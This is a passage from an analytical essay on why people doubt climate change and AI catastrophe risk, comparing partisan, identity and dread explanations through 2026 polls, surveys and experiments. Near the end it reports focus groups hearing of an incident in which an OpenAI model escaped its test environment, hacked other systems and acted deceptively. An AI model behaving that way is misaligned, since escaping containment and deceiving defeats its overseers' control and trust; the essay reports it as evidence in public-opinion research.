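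Haltinner and colleagues found that skeptics who weren't worried about climate change mostly weren't worried about pollution or habitat loss either. Worry about climate change correlated with worry about pollution at 0.64 and with worry about habitat loss at 0.63. If denial relieved fear of climate change in particular, skeptics who were calm about the climate might still worry about these other problems. Instead, they seem to worry less about the environment in general, although part of the correlation may come from some people giving higher ratings to everything.

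Physical measurements could detect fear that people don't report. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* describes climate anxiety as persistent worry with bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, sweating and tension. Researchers could show deniers and believers a film about climate disasters and record how much they sweat. If the deniers said they felt nothing but sweated as much as the believers, that would be a reason to suspect hidden fear. But anger makes people sweat too, and a film about climate change may well annoy a denier, so the experiment would also need a comparison film that irritates deniers without threatening them, perhaps one that argues against their views on an unrelated political issue.

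A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether fear or doubt came first. If the hidden-anxiety explanation is right, fear should rise, then doubt should rise, and then fear should fall. The interviews would have to be fairly close together, because yearly interviews could miss the fear of someone who was frightened in March but a calm denier by June. Wullenkord also calls for studies over time and for experiments.

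An experiment could give people another explanation for their discomfort. Suppose everyone drinks a glass of water and then reads a frightening article about the climate, but half are told, falsely, that the water contains something that will make them jittery. Those who can blame the drink for their discomfort have less need to relieve it by doubting the article. If they end up less skeptical than the others, discomfort must have been causing some of the doubt. If both groups are equally skeptical, that would count against the hidden-anxiety explanation, provided the article did make people uncomfortable.

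Researchers could also weaken people's denial and see whether their fear increases. Tohidi and colleagues came close to doing this with ordinary news articles, which made skeptics more concerned without significantly changing their negative emotions overall. If doubt had been suppressing a great deal of fear, some of that fear should have appeared. But the skeptics' beliefs changed only slightly and most remained skeptics, so their defenses may have stayed largely intact.

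### Why politics predicts denial better in some countries

Some of the strongest evidence that politics matters comes from the United States, which is an unusual case. In the spring of 2016, researchers asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about the cause of climate change, their political views, their values, and four conspiracy theories unrelated to the climate, such as those about the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana. The table shows how strongly some of the answers correlated with climate skepticism.

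| | Right-wing views | Hierarchical values | Belief in conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.16 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Average of all 25 countries and territories | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Right-wing views accounted for 19% of the variance in skepticism in the United States. The average correlation across all 25 countries and territories was 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1%. The United States also had the highest correlations for the survey's two other measures, individualism and conservatism. Across all the countries, about three-quarters of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. With only about 160 usable answers per country, many of the correlations for individual countries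 could be off by about 0.15, but the difference between the United States and the average of the others is far too large to be due to chance.

These results may explain why party looked twice as important as ideology in the 2016 meta-analysis. The meta-analysis took its party figure entirely from the United States and Australia, the two countries in this survey where right-wing views were most strongly linked to skepticism.

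They are also a problem for the idea that conspiracy theories comfort people who are afraid of climate change. If fear drew people everywhere to such theories and from there to climate denial, we would expect believers in other conspiracies to be more skeptical about the climate in most countries. On average, they were not more skeptical outside the United States. It seems that conspiracy believers need to hear from someone they listen to that climate change is a hoax, and Americans have had more chances to hear it.

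Ideology was more closely linked with skepticism in countries that emit more carbon per person. Those countries tend to depend more on fossil fuels, so their industries have more reason to spread doubt and their citizens have more to give up. This pattern fits both the party-cue and solution-aversion accounts. The dread account could explain it only if right-wing people in high-emitting countries were especially frightened of climate change, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

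Hornsey and colleagues found in 2016 that free-market ideology was more strongly linked with disbelief outside the United States than inside it. This doesn't contradict the 25-country survey, in which the United States was the extreme case, because that survey didn't measure free-market ideology. Perhaps people in most countries who dislike regulation have a reason to doubt climate change, whereas being on the right matters mainly where right-wing parties have made climate change an issue.

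The German results are harder to reconcile. In the 25-country survey, right-wing views had no clear link with skepticism in Germany, yet Wullenkord found a correlation of 0.38 there between authoritarianism and literal denial. Her sample was much larger, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. The measures also differ, since a German who calls himself right-wing may be a moderate Christian Democrat, while someone who scores high on authoritarianism wants strict laws and obedience. Wullenkord notes that her measure may not be the same as placing oneself on the right. Leka and Furnham found a clear political divide in their European sample and conclude that the divide is international. But they did not report results by country, and 71% of their participants were graduates.

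In Wullenkord's German survey, people who thought the system was fair were slightly less likely to deny the facts of climate change (r = −0.12), although system justification theory predicts that they will be more likely to. She suggests that in a country with a high standard of living and a decent safety net, calling the system fair may be a reasonable judgment rather than a defense of privilege. Whatever the explanation, a motive to defend the existing order can't be a universal cause of denial if people who defend it are sometimes less likely to deny the facts.

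In Sweden, the best predictor depends on what people doubt. *Shades of Swedish climate scepticism* (Lindvall and Mendy, 2026) surveyed 5,280 people and separated doubts about the science from response skepticism, which here covers doubts about whether climate policy is needed or will work. Distrust of scientists was the strongest predictor of doubts about the science. A traditional, authoritarian and nationalist outlook predicted both kinds of doubt, but it predicted response skepticism more strongly. Many Swedes who dislike climate policy on cultural grounds therefore seem to accept the science.

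Other Swedish research also links denial to distrust. Among the attitudes compared, distrust of public television was one of the strongest predictors of climate denial, along with right-wing economic views and hostility to feminism. Once researchers accounted for such attitudes, party preference added little or nothing to the prediction. This fits the view that people doubt climate change because they distrust those who report it, although supporters of some parties may have learned that distrust from their leaders.

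Politics is a strong predictor of denial in the United States, but a weak or inconsistent one in many other countries. The 25-country survey did not measure fear, so we can't conclude that fear predicts denial there instead. A person in Germany or Japan who doubts that humans are warming the planet may be afraid, badly informed, suspicious of scientists, or not very interested.

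## Whether doubt about AI risk follows party lines

In the United States, party is one of the best predictors of doubt about climate change, but politicians disagreed about the climate for years before voters divided sharply. The debate over AI is at an earlier stage. If the identity account applies to doubt about AI risk, Americans should be starting to divide over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, with doubt growing on the side whose leaders dismiss the danger. Pollsters asked about AI constantly in 2026, but much of their polling did not measure whether people believed it could cause a catastrophe.

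### What polls about AI measure

People who tell pollsters that AI worries them may dislike the technology, want the government to regulate it, or believe that it could cause a catastrophe. Only the last of these bears directly on AI risk skepticism. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may hate AI but think that talk of extinction is hype. A programmer who enjoys using AI may still think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone. A parent may want strict rules for chatbots without having any opinion about extinction.

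Many polls mainly measure dislike of AI. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports an NBC News survey in which 46% of registered voters had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones. Republicans were evenly split, 33% each way, while 56% of Democrats were negative and 20% positive. The parties clearly differed, but people could have been thinking of job losses, electricity bills or cheating at school.

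Some polls ask about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a lower figure from another poll that month. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters, when asked directly, thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The word "concerned" probably explains much of the difference, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well say that it concerns her. The number of skeptics therefore depends heavily on the question, so it is only safe to compare parties within the same poll.

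### Expectations, regulation and use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Respondents said what impact they thought AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate it. Heavy users were respondents who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users were those who had not used it at all.

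| | Expect a negative impact | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| Non-users | 54% | 71% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 63% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 74% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 70% |

Democrats and Republicans barely differed in their expectations. The sample had 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about seven points for the difference between them, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Non-users and heavy users differed by 25 points. On regulation, however, the parties differed by 22 points, while non-users and heavy users differed by only 8.

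Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. There is a hint in Annenberg's previous survey, in February and March, that avoidance explains part of the gap. Non-users' and heavy users' expectations were then only 12 points apart, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21% by the summer. Most of the same people took part both times. If some light users came to dislike AI and stopped using it, non-users would have become more negative as a group even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

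AI use may also be related differently to fear of extinction than to views of AI's overall impact. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 37% of non-users. Frequent users in early 2023 were probably people who followed AI closely, so the pattern may have changed. But it shows why a poll about AI's overall impact can't be used to measure concern about catastrophe.

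58% of Republicans thought that a Republican administration had regulated AI too little. This sets AI apart from climate change, where Republicans who read a forecast were much less likely to accept it when the proposed remedy was regulation.

Annenberg also asked about AI's effects on particular areas of life, and the parties differed most on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. The gap was only nine points on privacy and on children's safety online. Americans seem to divide most over AI when it affects an issue that already divided them. Opposition to local data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, rose in both parties between the two surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The administration wanted more data centers built, so Republicans were evidently not just following its lead.

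### Whether conservatives and liberals disagree about catastrophe

The clearest evidence of a political divide over AI catastrophe is that liberals have become more worried while conservatives' concern has barely changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

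Three other polls asked about danger, though less directly about AI and extinction. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, but those risks could include fraud and unemployment. A separate YouGov survey asked whether any technology might end the human race, so people worried about nuclear weapons could also say yes. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans chose one of the top two levels on a five-level scale of how risky AI would be for society.

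The table sets these results beside Annenberg's and beside Gallup's 2026 figures on the cause of global warming.

| What people said | Source | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could end humanity (concerned), 2023 | YouGov | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| AI could end humanity (concerned), 2026 | YouGov | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| A technology could end humanity (concerned) | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |
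| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is highly risky for society | Eom and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Warming is due more to human activity | Gallup | 90% | 28% | 62 |

The difference between AI and climate is larger when measured by the share of variance that politics accounts for than by percentage-point gaps. If half of the people are on each side, a 17-point gap around these percentages corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so politics accounts for 3% of the variance in concern about extinction. The 24-point gap corresponds to 6% of the variance, and the climate gap, with a correlation of about 0.63, corresponds to 40%.

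But the AI gap has grown quickly. Democrats and Republicans took 11 years, from 1997 to 2008, to go from agreement to a 35-point gap on whether the effects of global warming had begun. On AI and extinction, liberals and conservatives reached about half that gap in three years. It is hard to say when the change happened. The gaps were small in Annenberg's summer survey and in Eom and colleagues' survey, but larger in the September polls. The election campaign may have divided people, or questions about serious danger may divide people more than questions about overall impact.

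The gap opened because liberals became more worried about AI, while conservatives' answers hardly changed. This fits poorly with the idea that conservatives have been turning to denial. On climate change, by contrast, Republicans became less convinced.

It is still odd that conservatives' views didn't change. AI became far more capable between the two YouGov polls, and by the autumn of 2026 even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If this news frightened liberals, it should have frightened some conservatives too. Perhaps conservatives heard it but politicians they trust reassured them. Or perhaps the news had little effect on anyone, and liberals grew worried because they associated AI with a president they dislike. Either story could fit the identity account, but the second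 explains only why liberals believe in the risk, not why conservatives doubt it.

### Who is in charge of AI

Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier surveys, going back to 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say this. A conservative outlook therefore doesn't automatically make people relaxed about AI.

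Some opinions about AI changed after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, in a way that suggests people were reacting to the president as well as the technology. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The parties had agreed in 2024 on whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence that they would.

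This complicates any comparison with climate change, because the danger from AI depends on who oversees it. A Democrat who thinks the Trump administration will not enforce safety rules has a reason to consider a catastrophe more likely, and a Republican who trusts the administration has a reason to consider it less likely. Both may be wrong about the administration for reasons other than protecting their identity. By contrast, whether humans caused the warming of the past century does not depend on who is president, so a person who changes her answer after an election is probably reasoning badly.

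Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X are also more popular with Republicans, though people may judge some of them as social media companies rather than AI companies. Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Republicans may have taken his order as a party cue and lowered their opinion of Anthropic, but the poll had not included the company before, so there is no earlier score to compare. These scores also don't show whether people doubt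 AI risk, since a person can admire OpenAI and fear what it is building.

Party matters far more when a question names politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on regulating AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about ten points wider. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the center, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." If he is right, public opinion on AI in early 2026 was roughly like public opinion on climate change before the Kyoto Protocol.

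### Does ideology shape what people want done?

Two large academic studies seem to disagree about whether AI is a partisan subject. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The researchers asked about 6,000 American and Canadian adults how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method to sort them into four types by their patterns of answers. Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while others expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money. The optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, while people who felt threatened preferred policies that protect existing jobs. These beliefs aligned with party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could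 easily exploit the division.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no such alignment. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

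People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Being on the left or the right made no clear difference to the kind of regulation people chose, or to whether they wanted any.

Both studies can be right. Borwein and colleagues asked about economic winners and losers, the traditional subject of disputes between left and right, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg's result on ideology combines seven countries, and only about one in seven respondents was American. On climate change, a large American divide was not visible in a similar average. Politics could also affect people's preferences indirectly, by changing how risky they think AI is. Neither study included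 a question about whether AI might cause human extinction.

Results from elsewhere are just as mixed. In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of various uses of AI outweigh the disadvantages. The website Clearer Thinking reports a study of 16 worries about AI in which political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, the worries on the list that most resemble older political disputes. The whole statistical model, which included several demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variance in concern.

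### What voters hear from politicians

The Trump administration has given Republicans a cue mostly about regulation. In March 2026, the White House published a plan that focused on overriding state AI laws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Trump has also opposed slowing down AI development, arguing that this would give China an advantage.

A Republican could accept that argument and still think AI might end humanity. This may be why the gap between conservatives and liberals on the pace of AI is larger than the change in conservatives' own views on extinction. Ortutay and Sanders report that in a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China highly important. Most people in both parties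 wanted the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

Solution aversion could lead people who oppose slowing AI development to doubt that AI is dangerous. Someone who hears that reducing the risk would let China take the lead has a reason to decide that the risk is small. Researchers could test this as Campbell and Kay did for climate change, by giving all participants the same warning about AI but telling some that the solution is a ban on development and others that it is more spending on safety research.

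Democratic leaders have begun to send cues in the other direction. Senator Chris Van Hollen called in September for the country to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place. But in the November midterms, Democrats campaigned more on data centers and the power of technology companies than on extinction. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) mentions Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas after promising an immediate halt to new data centers, and Sherrod Brown, who called his Republican opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers."

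The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and observers disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Hashim could still be right, because someone who had already decided to vote Democratic could have named AI as one of many complaints.

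Campaign groups spent $72.3 million on AI-related races, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, is funded by investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. Public First, funded largely by Anthropic, favors binding safety rules and deliberately backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups attack candidates they see as too close to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Gage warns against reading much into these results, since most of the 11 were Republicans in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere.

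Public First wanted both Republicans and Democrats to warn voters about advanced AI, but its election losses left it with few Republican allies. If the warnings in the next Congress come mostly from Democrats, Republican voters may start to see them as a Democratic position. Merkley and Stecula think something similar happened with climate change.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI safety bill in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. Trump's signature would signal to Republicans that the danger is real, and would make a partisan divide like the one over climate change less likely. A veto after a debate along party lines would have the opposite effect.

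### Divisions inside the parties

Party cues work best when a party's leaders agree, and the leaders of both parties are divided on AI. Gage describes a "Tech Right" that wants rapid development and "MAGA populists", supporters of Trump who distrust large technology companies. The populists side with the left against data centers, and together they have been effective, with voters going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that Trump's order against state AI laws also challenged Republican states such as South Dakota.

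Trump's supporters are not always warier of AI than other Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 58% of MAGA Republicans were comfortable with autonomous weapons, compared with 40% of other Republicans and 27% of Democrats. People who object to a data center near their homes may still trust the military with AI.

Democrats have been divided too. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes a party caught between politicians who favor light regulation and an increasingly uneasy public. Leading the Future funds Democrats as well as Republicans, and one of the 11 defeated targets was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman.

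Voters don't yet see either party as clearly better at handling AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better able to handle it, and about three in ten of each said neither was. When Fox News (2026) asked voters to pick one party, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 13% of Republicans chose the Democrats. People who don't trust their party on a subject have less reason to adopt its position.

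### Technologists, investors and safety advocates

Doubt about AI risk may follow an identity other than party. A software engineer's colleagues, for example, may care far more about her opinion of AI than about her vote. For such people, the identity account would predict that doubt follows profession or subculture, and that those who build AI or invest in it dismiss the danger.

The little survey evidence there is suggests that technology workers are about as likely to be concerned as Americans overall. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology could end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. But the survey counted anyone who had ever worked in technology, including people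 who had repaired printers or sold software, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, perhaps because its members expect to gain more from AI or know more about its benefits. But they also preferred government authority over company authority more strongly, which we would not expect if they were simply defending business.

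Campaign donations show that a financial stake in AI doesn't determine what people say about its dangers. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while Anthropic, which also sells AI, gave $40 million to Public First, a group on the safety side. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund another group on that side. In the early climate debate, by contrast, the industries with the most to lose mostly disputed the science. A Republican who trusts business leaders more than scientists or officials can hear about AI's dangers from business leaders. That should make it harder for doubt to become a mark of being pro-business, though some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to burden smaller rivals with regulation.

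Identity can support belief in the danger as well as doubt. Suppose a student becomes convinced that AI might destroy humanity and takes a job at a safety organization. Ten years later, her salary, friendships and reputation may all depend on that belief. She would then have much the same motive to find fault with evidence that the danger is small as an AI investor would with evidence that it is large. But in both cases the belief may have come first. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on safety, and people who think it will make everyone rich are more likely to invest in it, so a difference of opinion between the two groups doesn't show that either is protecting an identity.

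Researchers could adapt the skin cream and gun control experiment to AI risk. They could give investors and safety advocates a table of made-up results on whether a safety test reduces accidents, and switch the column headings for half of each group. If investors made more mistakes when the correct answer favored the test, and advocates made more when it went against the test, identity would be a plausible cause of those mistakes. The researchers would also need to measure what each person already believed about such tests.

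### How far the identity account fits

The identity account currently explains Americans' attitudes to AI companies and regulation better than it explains their doubt about catastrophe. In September 2026, 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, while 39% of liberals did not say they were. A large share of the skeptics therefore belong to the side whose politicians are more likely to warn about AI, so party loyalty can't explain their doubt. More likely explanations are that they distrust the forecasters, aren't interested, or have honestly judged the danger to be small.

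That could change quickly. The most direct sign would be a fall in conservatives' concern about extinction while AI kept improving, since so far only liberals' concern has changed. Another would be a wider party gap among people who follow politics closely, because they are the first to learn what their side thinks. Eom and colleagues found that graduates and people with no more than a high school education saw almost equal risk in AI, but similar averages across education levels could hide opposite trends within the two parties, as they did with climate change.

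A change of president would also help show why Democrats are more worried. If the main reason is that they distrust the Trump administration, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat takes office, as confidence in regulation did when Trump returned. If concern about AI has become part of being a liberal, the gap should remain.

Without waiting for an election, researchers could show people the same paragraph on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, attribute it at random to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody, and then ask them how likely a catastrophe is. Repeating this every year would show whether the attribution was starting to matter more. Researchers should include the unattributed version to help tell whether any difference in answers between the two senators' versions comes from people following their own party or reacting against the other one.

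## Whether dread explains doubt about AI catastrophe

Party loyalty leaves much of Americans' doubt about AI catastrophe unexplained. Some campaigners for AI safety say people are doubtful because they can't bear to believe that AI might kill everyone.

### The charge and the steps behind it

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, argues that people cope with bad news through denial, especially news about their own death. It adds that warnings about AI conflict with things most people take for granted, such as that sensible people are in charge and that their children will grow old. People therefore look for another reason why scientists are raising the alarm, and may decide that AI companies are hyping their products or that safety advocates belong to a cult. PauseAI thinks these ideas appeal to people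 mainly because "they are comforting." Haltinner and Sarathchandra proposed much the same route from fear to conspiracy theory for climate skeptics.

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, support the charge that dread explains doubt with anecdotes in a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong about AI. Meindertsma says that many people seem to agree with him but would rather not think about it too much. He also thinks people find the danger easier to accept once they hear of something they could do about it, such as supporting a pause.

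For dread to cause doubt in this way, four things have to be true of the doubter:

1. She takes the warning seriously enough to be frightened.
2. She sees nothing that she or anyone else can do.
3. She relieves the fear by deciding that the danger isn't real, and doesn't merely avoid the subject.
4. She would have believed the warning if it had not frightened her.

The people who seem to agree with Meindertsma but change the subject don't reach the third step. They resemble the residents of Bygdaby, who accepted climate science but kept quiet about it.

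PauseAI says that most people first respond to AI risk with ridicule and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about the subject for a long time. It adds that superintelligent AI doesn't trigger instinctive fear as heights and snakes do. If people disbelieve before they become afraid, fear can't have caused their disbelief.

Meindertsma's experience followed that order. He thought about AI safety for years without feeling scared. After he saw GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, he began to picture what could go wrong in his own life. For about two months he cried every few days, but he went on believing in the danger. Ivanov had panic attacks and then changed careers to work on AI safety. These two campaigners are a biased sample, because anyone whom fear had turned into a skeptic would not be campaigning. But they show that a person can feel this dread and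 still believe in the danger.

PauseAI's best-known example is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI who now warns about it. He said he had not taken the danger seriously earlier because a researcher's ego makes it hard to believe that his life's work might threaten humanity, and because he "didn't want to think too much about it." This motive for doubt has more to do with pride and guilt than with fear of dying, and it could affect many AI researchers but hardly anyone else.

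Meindertsma describes three ways people cope with the danger. Some deny it, some decide it would be good for AI to replace humans, and some, like him, try to prevent a catastrophe. If fear can lead to all three, something other than fear must determine which people become skeptics.

### Voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

The Argument's 2026 poll, which Jain reported, seems to show widespread denial. Of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

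That leaves about 2% who did both. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of the other voters. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were evidently not much more likely than others to make it a priority.

These voters are not AI risk skeptics, so the poll can't show that dread makes people doubt the risk. It might show implicatory denial, for example in a mother who thinks AI will probably kill her children but votes based on tax policy. That would be denial only if she puts the thought aside because it disturbs her, which the pollsters didn't ask about.

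She may instead feel helpless. If she thinks no politician can stop AI, she has no reason to choose a candidate on that basis. Or she may put more immediate problems first. She could name only two issues, and if she expects extinction in 60 years, a rent increase in March may seem more pressing. Jain favors this kind of explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives.

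Some of the 27% may also not believe what they told the pollster. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end of the world was near. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of a national sample of 1,409 Americans said the world would end within their lifetime. Someone who already expects the end of the world may readily agree that AI could cause it, without having thought much about AI.

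Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking when people expect extinction and whether they think anyone could prevent it. They could then describe a workable treaty to half the sample and ask everyone to rank the issues again. Voters who feel helpless should move AI up their list after reading about the treaty, while those who expect extinction in 60 years should mostly leave it where it was.

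### How people respond to warnings about extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about three times, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

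Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster, scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and their best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction messages to fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Only the first of these reasons involves dread, and the paper bases it on terror management theory, whose best-known effect has not held up in large replications.

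The results fit that explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also evoke mass death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did better still, although people in focus groups on that theme kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Americans hardly searched for "AI regulation" until news of such suicides spread in August 2025. A teenager's death is at least as upsetting as a forecast about superintelligence, and easier to imagine. People seem to have responded less to the extinction messages because they were abstract.

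Another limitation is that choosing between messages only ranks them, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded people. No one reported how frightened they felt or how likely they thought extinction was. Someone already sure AI will kill everyone might still think a message about jobs would bring in more signatures.

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that most people would dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies." That is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Soares made its case to an audience at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterward. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions.

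About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

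If dread produced disbelief quickly, we would expect at least a few newcomers to become more doubtful after an hour of hearing that everyone might die. But people who are frightened of the subject probably don't attend an evening talk about it, and the attendees already thought extinction about as likely as not. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group, and they warn that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

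Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they dropped out because the talk upset them, the average would be misleading. They would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each to cancel the increase among the 89 who answered both. That seems unlikely, since most of those 89 did not change their estimates.

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups that were closer to the general public, since it tested conservative and liberal men and women separately. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, participants heard that the heads of AI companies were warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, new groups heard about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Many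 were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

If dread causes doubt, a more frightening message with the same evidence should meet more resistance. The August message was more frightening but also contained better evidence, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of fear. The comparison does suggest that the July skeptics doubted the danger because nobody had given them a good reason to believe in it, though Engagious also changed other parts of the script and published no figures.

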